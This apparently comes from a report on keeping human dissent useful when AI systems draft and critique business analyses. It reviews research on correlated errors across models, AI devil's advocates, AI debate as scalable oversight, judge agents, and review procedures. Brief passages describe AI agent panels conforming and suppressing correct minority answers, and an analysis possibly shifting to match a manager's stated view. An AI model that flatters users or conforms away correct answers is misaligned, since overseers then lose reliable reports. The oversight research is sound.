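Data on human forecasters give some idea of how much a shared source matters. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyzed the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which some people worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams, and three members 1.21 times as often. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Teams may not have formed at random, so seeing one another's forecasts may not fully explain the extra shared errors.

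In the five-reviewer example, two reviewers who read the analysis both miss a flaw 1.25 times as often as two independent reviewers would, and three reviewers all miss it 1.75 times as often as three independent ones. So the example assumes a stronger shared influence than these teams showed. A document that argues for one answer might well have more influence than a teammate's number, but nobody has measured this for rebuttals.

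### Groups that stop exploring

People in a cascade ignore what they privately know. Sharing everything might prevent that, but Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, found that full sharing creates a problem of its own. Two thousand people played hiring managers in networks of ten. Over 50 rounds, each manager repeatedly hired from one of ten groups of candidates, distinguished only by color, and learned whether the hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others also saw the choices and results of the other nine.

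Sharing helped managers find the best group of candidates sooner and earn 17 percent more when one group was in fact the best. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing earned them nothing extra, but they still crowded into a few groups. In more than 78 percent of these trials, one group received over half of the final hires. Early luck made one group look slightly better, everyone saw the same results, and hardly anyone kept testing the others. Simulated managers who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule also crowded, so crowding does not require a reasoning error. Managers played by the language model GPT-4o crowded the most, with about 80 percent of hires going to one group.

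A later preprint of this work, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals. It concludes that the effect of sharing depends on how clearly the options differ.

That partly supports giving everyone the same analysis. If closing the warehouse is clearly the best option, a shared document should help the managers choose it sooner. If closing it, keeping it and subletting half of it are about equally good, settling early on closure costs little in expected profit, just as the crowding in the experiment did the managers no harm. The loss comes later if rents rise and subletting becomes the better choice, because managers who stopped looking into it after reading one page won't notice. They also have fewer chances to learn than Gao and Bai's players, who got feedback 50 times, because a firm can close a given warehouse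 only once.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Reviewers who consult different AI systems may still miss the same errors, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

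Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to screen résumés and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people randomly and independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected. But a good applicant whom one model misjudged would have been much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

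Later work finds the same pattern in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges with the same accuracy would have. Adjusting for how hard the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation between their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

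Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this as a number of independent judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time. The errors of the five human reviewers in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.375 after they read the analysis, so by this formula they are equivalent to two independent reviewers.

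Kohli estimated that panels of people on the same task were about twice as independent as the models. But the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people gave, so some of the models' shared errors may be sensible disagreements with the majority. The estimate also treated people as interchangeable, which may exaggerate their independence.

The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss half of all flaws, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent reviewers would. The pairwise correlation is then zero, but the share of flaws that all three miss can vary. That share is zero if each flaw is missed by either exactly two reviewers or none, and a quarter if each flaw is missed by either exactly one reviewer or all three.

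*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems could have faulty answer keys. Whatever the exact rate, an organization that finds its reviewers seldom agree in pairs has not shown that someone will catch the worst flaws.

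Most of these tests used short questions with answer keys. Models also converge on business advice, which rarely has an answer key. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade, a Spanish business school, that put workplace dilemmas to seven models in 15,000 simulations. Each model had to choose between two strategies, such as automating jobs or using technology to assist the people who do them. The models usually favored the same fashionable option, although the researchers had expected the choice to vary with the details of the situation. The models often kept this preference even after the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

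Neither option was right or wrong, so the study shows that the models agreed but not that they were mistaken. A strategy may be popular because it works. But if a manager asks three models whether to consolidate two warehouses and all three recommend it, she may have learned mostly what business writers currently think of consolidation. If her competitors ask too, the whole industry could consolidate at once, leaving no firm to show how the alternative turned out. Whether an organization can choose or instruct models so that they disagree usefully is a separate question.

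### Reviewers who rarely find anything

The break-even calculation treats reviewers' skill as fixed, even though reviewers would find flaws much less often in AI drafts. When people write the drafts and 40 percent are flawed, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of flaws finds one in about every six drafts. If an AI system writes them and 6 percent are flawed, the same reviewer finds a flaw in about one of every 42. Someone who reads one draft a week would go most of a year between finds, on average.

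When errors are rare, people can miss a larger share of them even if their skill hasn't declined. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people who searched cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did, because they had learned to give up sooner. Reading a business plan is a different task, but reviewers who expect to find no errors have a similar reason to hurry.

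The evidence is less clear on whether people also lose the ability to judge. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers made the AI reliable by removing the items it got wrong.

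Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI than before talking to it. But when they judged new items alone right after using it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of that drop came from failing to recognize fakes. This failure matters to organizations because their reviewers have to notice the bad item among many good ones.

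Accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the AI, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this could be chance, so the study doesn't establish a lasting loss. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the larger drop. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group of people who went a month without it. The firmer result is that repeated explanations, all of them correct, did not teach people to judge for themselves. In an exploratory analysis, people whose AI asked them guiding questions did better on fakes before the AI helped them, while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start did worse. These correlations can't show what caused the difference, but a list of finished rebuttals is closer to giving away the answer than to asking guiding questions.

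InfoQ (2026) reports that an Anthropic study of software developers raised the possibility that AI help causes people to lose the debugging and checking skills they need to oversee AI-written code. That study tested comprehension immediately after a task, so it also doesn't show the long-term effects.

AI can also reduce the number of errors that reviewers share. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, some participants had AI help for the first 15 cases and none for the next 15. On those later cases they made far fewer errors in common than people who had never had help, with an average common-error score of 18 compared with 32. They had apparently learned from the AI without all picking up the same blind spots, which made their combined judgments more accurate. But this benefit was measured after the help stopped, so it may not apply to most firms that adopt an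 AI system, since they intend to keep using it.

A moderate loss of skill would not by itself overturn the case for AI drafts. If each reviewer became a quarter less likely to catch any flaw, all five would miss a flaw 35 percent of the time instead of 30, and the break-even rate would fall from 10.5 to 8.9 percent. The firm where 6 percent of AI drafts are flawed would still be better off than it was with human drafts. But if the AI system became unavailable and people wrote the drafts again, the weakened reviewers would let 6.7 percent of plans go ahead with a flaw, more than twice the original 3.1 percent.

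## Can AI supply the dissent itself?

An organization short of human critics can ask an AI system to write the criticism too. The system might argue against the proposal, pass on an employee's objection anonymously, or check another AI system's writing. In experiments, AI critics have improved some group decisions, and people have judged unfamiliar claims better after reading two AI systems argue opposite sides. But when an AI relayed junior members' objections anonymously, the juniors felt less safe than with no AI. None of these experiments started from an analysis that already answered the objections.

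### Challenging the AI or the majority

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added an AI critic to groups already getting advice from a different AI. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three. For each of eight criminal defendants, participants first predicted alone whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by chat, and voted.

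The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offenses out of RiskComp's training data. In the experiment, the program was right about only 37.5 percent of this group, compared with 62.5 percent of other defendants. The practice cases included no one from the group, so participants had no warning of the weakness.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 played the role, opposing either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. One version posted three short criticisms at the start and then stopped. The other replied throughout, whenever someone gave a reason for the side it opposed.

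Only the advocate that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations. If groups get roughly 60 percent of cases right, that is 6 or 7 percentage points, or about one more correct decision in every 15. The evidence is thin because the p-value was 0.047 and the researchers compared four versions with the control group. Even if none of the versions worked, the chance that at least one would differ this much from the control group, in either direction, could be as high as one in six.

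No version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had trained on, though a critic would have been most useful for the others. The advocate had RiskComp's prediction but no information about the program's training data, so it could not explain why RiskComp was unreliable for some defendants. Chiang and colleagues suggest supplying that information.

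Challenging the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were unconvincing, or that the challenge lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. People may also find it easier to give up a program's prediction than their own. If so, a firm should have an AI critic challenge the AI analysis before managers adopt its conclusion, because after that the critic would be challenging the majority.

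The groups that made the most accurate decisions rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than groups without an advocate did. A firm that chose its AI critic by asking staff which one they liked could easily drop the one that improved their decisions.

### When the dissenter is junior

Members of those groups had equal standing, unlike a shift supervisor and a manager. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior." The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors toward a safe choice and juniors toward a bold one, and the seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o posted a gentle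 counterargument after about every eight messages.

With the AI, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. Their psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this increase could be due to chance. One junior felt less alone, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome would be the same anyway. A senior said the AI had been a useful trigger at first but became easier to ignore as the discussion went on.

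In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed a more protective design. The junior sends an objection privately to the AI, which paraphrases it and posts it as the AI's own opinion. They expected this to make dissenters feel safer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested that idea with 96 people in 24 groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026). Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also relayed private messages from the junior member, through a channel the seniors did not know about. Juniors' scores in the counterargument-only groups match those from the 2025 experiment, so these are probably the same 12 groups, which would mean they don't independently confirm the earlier result.

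| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

An AI that only offered counterarguments left juniors feeling more satisfied and less marginalized, but no safer. An AI that relayed their messages made all three ratings worse. Juniors typed more when they had the private channel, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that the channel increased participation. Groups followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time, but neither the safe nor the bold option was correct, so the experiment can't show whether either AI helped catch errors.

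Interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had written, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior watched the group dismiss their own opinion and couldn't defend it without giving up anonymity. The message also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

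These results come from only 12 juniors with each kind of AI, in a simulated hierarchy where the worst punishment was a lost bonus. Anonymity may matter more to someone who could lose a job, and Lee and colleagues say relaying might still help where open dissent risks severe punishment.

A relay seems especially unsuitable for objections like the supervisor's. "The dock floods every spring" is strong evidence from someone who works there, but if an AI posts it as its own view, the manager may think the AI made it up. The AI could instead attribute the report to an unnamed employee who has worked at the dock. That would preserve the evidence, though on a small crew it might reveal who spoke. The experiment did not test this.

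### Drawing out what people know

An AI could also interrupt a discussion to help people share facts it doesn't have. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this on a hidden profile task, in which 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and rated how helpful it would be to summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative. It stepped in when a rating passed 70 out of 100. Its only information about the candidates came from the chat.

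Without AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 percent). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (57 percent) when the AI wrote to the whole group, and in the same number when it wrote to each member privately. Groups in which the AI wrote to the whole group also brought up more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member held, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. This is close to the help the warehouse firm needs, because the AI drew out facts it did not have.

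The devil's advocate may have contributed little to this result. Nearly all participants with AI also saw a summary, and the researchers did not test the three kinds of message separately. They counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with AI reached unanimity much more often and wrote almost 60 percent more messages of agreement, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a last holdout to accept the right answer. The task gave each member reasons to favor a different candidate, whereas managers who have all read the same persuasive analysis may start out in agreement.

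*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose a host city for a sporting event. Groups with a GPT-4o facilitator shared more information than groups without one but did not make significantly better choices, and neither did groups with a human facilitator. The tasks and models differ too much between the experiments to show whether the devil's advocate accounts for the better result in 2026.

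### Two models and a judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They reasoned that a judge who could not find a flaw alone might recognize it once the opposing system pointed it out, and that lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie.

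*Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debating agents chose the pixels, because each agent had a reason to reveal whatever counted against the other's answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI defends one answer and the judge can question it. The warehouse analysis is a form of consultancy, even though it lists objections, because one system wrote both sides. A second system arguing to keep both warehouses could point out that a log with no closures doesn't prove the dock stayed open. It still wouldn't have any information about the flood, but its objection would give the manager a reason to ask whether the dock had ever closed.

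Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known early evidence for debate. Their debaters could read a story that the judges could not. After a debate, human judges answered 88 percent of questions about the story correctly and weaker AI judges 76 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a 2024 result showing the opposite in consultancy. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants were defending the right answer, and so made more mistakes.

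Later work is more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judging factual claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, while AI judges given human personas reached 78.5 percent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that debate has not consistently helped when judges have the same information as the debaters.

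In their own study, 507 people chose between two statements about little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Some then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve among those who questioned a single consultant instead (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after).

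Even after the improvement, readers' accuracy was not reliably better than chance. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate and that the number with the right answer rose from 38 to 53, while coin tosses would have given about 46 right answers. The debate may have weakened mistaken beliefs more than it helped people find the right answer. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, when the researchers combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence. When people instead discussed the debate together, they gained nothing beyond what they had gained from reading it.

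Consultancy may also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate, because the consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If a real adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a manager who always follows the advice will be too. A debate would give the wrong side an equally skilled advocate in every case, so it would be worthwhile only if it made the manager a very good judge. *Confirmation bias* describes a fairer comparison, open consultancy, in which the AI picks the side it defends. But an AI system told to defend the boss's plan has not picked its side, so the usual test, in which the side is assigned, is a reasonable model of that case.

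Two models may be more useful when they work together to settle a disagreement than when they argue opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), collaboration gave better results than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The judges were small AI models, so managers might respond differently.

### Judge agents

A judge agent is an AI system that checks another system's work before a person relies on it. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of the field, contrasts judge agents, which can evaluate work step by step, with models that only score a finished answer. Judge agents could also spare people arguments like the ones the consultants had with GPT-4, since an agent can check the same claim twenty times without tiring.

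*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents with opposing roles succeeded in 92.1 percent of 522 financial analysis sessions, while single agents were 60 percent accurate on the same tasks. It also gives a baseline error rate of 75 percent, which doesn't match the 60 percent accuracy, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Each agent on the team had a narrower job than a single agent would, which may explain part of the gain. Financial analysis suits this approach because a program can check whether figures add up.

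AI systems can also fall into something like groupthink. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes Gu and colleagues' study of 3,600 medical cases, in which teams of AI agents sometimes agreed confidently on the same wrong answer. Depending on the dataset, the teams suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24 to 38 percent of cases.

Carro and colleagues found similar conformity when AI models acted as judges. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but it did not help panels of seven copies of one model. Reading a debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but cut that of Gemma-3-4B,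 a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Today's best models are stronger than any of these, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

In the warehouse case, a judge agent could check whether each cited record exists, whether the numbers match, and whether the reply answers the question. It might report that the maintenance log lists repairs but not where the trucks went, which would be more useful than a general verdict that the analysis is sound.

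### Can a machine's criticism replace a person's?

An AI critic is an assigned dissenter that nobody believes is sincere, and assigned dissent made people in Nemeth's experiments defend their original views. Chiang and colleagues hoped a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but its instructions determined which side it took. Sincerity matters less when people can check the criticism. If the AI says the analysis counted December's stock twice, a manager can look at the spreadsheet. Sincerity matters more when the criticism is a matter of judgment, such as whether the closure is too risky, which seems consistent with the seniors ignoring the AI. Even then, an AI's disagreement may make it easier for a person with a sincere doubt to speak, as it apparently did for one of the juniors.

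The critic may also share the first model's blind spots. Engelland (2026), writing for Thomson Reuters, therefore advises executives to use systems that preserve disagreement among different models. The mixed panels of judges give that advice some support, but different information, such as delivery records, may help more than a different model. If no record shows the problem, the critic can still write a question for the dock crew, such as whether trucks ever have to go elsewhere, and their answer would be more useful than further arguments from the files.

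Planners can also answer the AI critic in advance. They could run it privately, add replies to its 15 criticisms, and give the board a list of 40 answered objections instead of 25. Better models won't necessarily prevent this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticize. The critique has worked if the planners fix the plan in response. If they only add replies, the firm can run a fresh critique after they submit the final version and show the board whatever remains unanswered.

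The most serious practical danger is that managers will cut human review because an AI has already reviewed the plans. Suppose a firm's plans contain 100 flaws, of which 60 are visible in the files and 40 are known only to staff. Human reviewers catch half of each kind. An AI critic catches 40 of the visible flaws and none of those known only to staff. Human reviewers are as likely to catch a flaw the AI finds as one it misses.

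| Who reviews the plans | Missed flaws visible in the files | Missed flaws known only to staff | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| AI critic, with people still catching half | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| AI critic, with people catching a quarter | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| AI critic alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |

In the third row, the firm misses fewer flaws overall than it did without the AI, so a manager could reasonably call the change a success. But it misses 50% more of the flaws that only staff could have reported, including ones like the flood. These figures are invented, and a firm with good records would have fewer flaws that only staff could report.

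A defender of the AI critic can reply that the table gives a reason to keep human review but no reason to drop the critic, which reduces missed flaws from 50 to 30 when people keep working as before. Reviewers who no longer have to check arithmetic could spend that time at the dock. If they then caught 60 percent of the flaws known only to staff, instead of half, the firm would miss 26 flaws in all, fewer than in any row of the table.

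## Which review procedures keep human dissent useful?

An AI critic can free reviewers from checking arithmetic, but the firm still needs a way to use what they know in the decision. The order of the work matters a lot. Staff can write down their views before they read the AI's case, someone can look for facts outside the file, and the manager can answer anyone who still objects. Researchers have tested the first idea many times, mostly on individuals doing short tasks, but have hardly tested the last.

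### Before anyone reads the analysis

At the warehouse firm, the operations manager will make the decision. Eight people whose work the closure would change, including the shift supervisor, will review the plan. Before they see the AI system's analysis, each gets one page that describes the options without recommending any. Without seeing one another's answers, they write down which option they favor, how sure they are, and their main doubt, and send this to a coordinator. This protects the first two steps of error correction, because people look for flaws before a finished argument directs their attention and voice a doubt before they can learn that the analysis has an answer to it.

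Medicine already uses cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to make doctors think again before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or first make their own choice, which they could then revise.

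When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once picked that ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people with a forcing function. Forcing functions also raised the rate of correct choices from 8 to 27 percent, but people with no AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so there is no sign that answering first worked better than a delay. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors.

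Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient barely changed, at 56 percent without forcing and 57 percent with it. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, so for the totals to be that close, it must have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing helps if the AI is right less than roughly 79 percent of the time and hurts if it is right more often.

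Later work has been less encouraging, showing that people can misjudge an AI's advice even when they answer first. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment in which 400 participants answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test and made two estimates of how many beans a jar held. They then received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the law school questions, where the advice was right half the time, their accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent. It would have reached 62 percent if they had always known when to switch.

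To help some participants, Bo and colleagues added a reminder to verify the advice, highlighted the words the model was least certain of, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument. These changes reduced overreliance but tended to make people reject good advice too. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law school questions. In their June 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin concluded from this experiment that friction can lower reliance on all advice without helping people tell good advice from bad. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

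People seem more likely to keep a recorded answer when they are sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which an AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when they had given their own the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9 percent when they had given it the highest. The supervisor may therefore keep his own view on the state of the dock and defer to the AI on whether the firm should close a warehouse, which is roughly how he ought to divide his trust.

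All these experiments test whether a private answer protects the person who wrote it. A private answer also gives the organization a written record of the objection. If the supervisor mentions the flood on Monday and reads a persuasive reply on Wednesday, he may drop the point, but the coordinator will still have his Monday answer.

If asked only for his main doubt, the supervisor might write that the closure feels rushed and not mention the flood, because he is so used to it that he doesn't think of it. The coordinator should also ask each person for facts about their own work, such as when trucks last had to go to the other site. The supervisor can then write that they went there for four days in April because the dock was under water. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for dividing up the problem like this. Seeing a model's top two answers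 to hard questions helped people when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same pattern.

The manager should also write down a standard before seeing the results. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research process in which people approve each choice of method before they can see its results. This is a form of pre-commitment, which keeps people from adjusting their standards to suit a result they like. The paper did not measure how the approvers behaved. The warehouse manager commits to a rule that the remaining site must be able to ship on all but two working days a year. The board in the Anthropic trial could have done the same by choosing between harvest per hectare and harvest per unit of cost before anyone had an estimate.

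### What the analysis should contain

An analysis can make checking easier by showing evidence instead of arguing. *Show me the evidence* reports an experiment in which 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could always open the two documents behind each verdict with one click. Of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's level of certainty, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who also got a written explanation. Polished replies to objections could discourage checking in the same way.

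However, the people who checked more were not measurably harder to mislead. They used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for people who read a justification of the verdict and 32.1 percent for those who read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. These differences could easily be chance. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. It does suggest that convenience matters a lot, because in earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked the links.

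For the warehouse, the reply about the site going out of service would be replaced with a dated extract from the maintenance log and a note on what the log covers. A reader can then see that the log lists only repairs, so it would omit a flood that required none. This mainly protects people's ability to notice problems, but it also helps the manager understand the supervisor correctly, since she can compare his report with the log itself instead of a confident sentence about it. Reviewers have to read more, and they can still misjudge what they read. Some participants in the fact-checking experiment found documents more credible because they contained statistics, although nothing showed where the numbers came from.

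The analysis could also include the strongest case for each option. According to IT之家, the team behind the Anthropic trial proposed that agents either present these cases or ask for the user's position first. The trial tested neither change. Including both cases would make it easier to object, because someone who prefers to keep both warehouses could cite a page of the firm's own analysis instead of opposing the whole document. But the second case would leave out the flood too. It could also mislead readers when one option is clearly better, since two equally polished cases make a choice look close. The system should therefore estimate the probability that each option is the better one.

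Asking for the user's view first also has drawbacks. The analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues studied often abandoned a side they had already taken when the agent disagreed. If the manager tells the system that she wants to close, its analysis may favor closing to match her view. The firm can avoid this second problem by keeping everyone's private notes out of the system until the analysis is finished.

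Every recommendation should come with a list of what would prove it wrong. The closest test of this is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). Its 214 participants used an AI that planned a writing task and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental load. Participants mistakenly thought the what-if questions were more helpful, and doing both seemed useless or even harmful.

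This is a reason to write the list as assumptions, each with a person or record that could disprove it. An entry such as "The remaining dock can take trucks on every working day (ask the dock crew)" gives reviewers someone to check with, whereas "What if the dock closed?" invites another reply. The exercise made participants look for assumptions themselves, so a list the AI system supplies may help less than one the reviewers write.

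A general warning that AI makes mistakes is the easiest measure to adopt. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed. In one trial they cite, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. The warehouse analysis, for example, could include a note that it rests only on written records and leaves out anything the crews handle informally.

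Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of their own possible automation bias. Under a 2026 amendment, this duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from August 2028 to other high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

### When to show the rebuttals

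The firm can give reviewers the 25 rebuttals with the analysis or withhold them until the reviewers have sent in their objections. No known experiment compares the two. Sharing the rebuttals at the start saves reviewers from writing up objections that already have good answers and lets them see what the list leaves out. Withholding the rebuttals means that a bad one can't stop a reviewer from raising a good objection.

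The five reviewers from the example of shared errors show how much might be at stake. All five missed a flaw 7.8 percent of the time when they worked independently and 29.6 percent of the time when they had read the rebuttals first. Suppose they record their objections, then read the rebuttals and look again. When the rebuttals seem to cover the flaw, the second look adds nothing, so each reviewer's chance of catching it stays at the original 0.4. When they don't, the gap in the list raises it to 0.7, as before. The probability that all five miss the flaw is then

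(0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = (0.078 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.040.

This is better than either of the other arrangements, but only if reviewers keep their recorded objections after the second reading. Suppose they can withdraw objections and do withdraw 60 percent of the good ones that a reply seems to cover, the same rate at which the analysts in the Anthropic trial switched sides when the agent disagreed with them. Each reviewer's chance of catching a covered flaw and pressing the point drops to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the flaw gets past all five 21 percent of the time, which removes most of the benefit.

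A reviewer who finds a reply convincing should be able to say so in a note without removing the objection. The objection should stay on the list until someone who didn't write the analysis has checked the reply against the evidence. An AI system can match objections to existing replies in minutes, but a person needs to confirm each match.

Withholding the rebuttals delays the decision by a few days and makes reviewers duplicate some work. That seems justified for a warehouse but not for a routine purchase. When the supervisor finally reads the reply about the maintenance records, he adds that the crews have never logged the floods there.

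### During the review

A red team should see the raw records as well as the finished analysis, and be free to question anyone in the firm without going through the managers who favor the plan. This access protects its ability to notice problems. No known study compares red teams with and without such access, so the argument for it rests on the hidden profile experiments, in which individual participants knew the missing facts.

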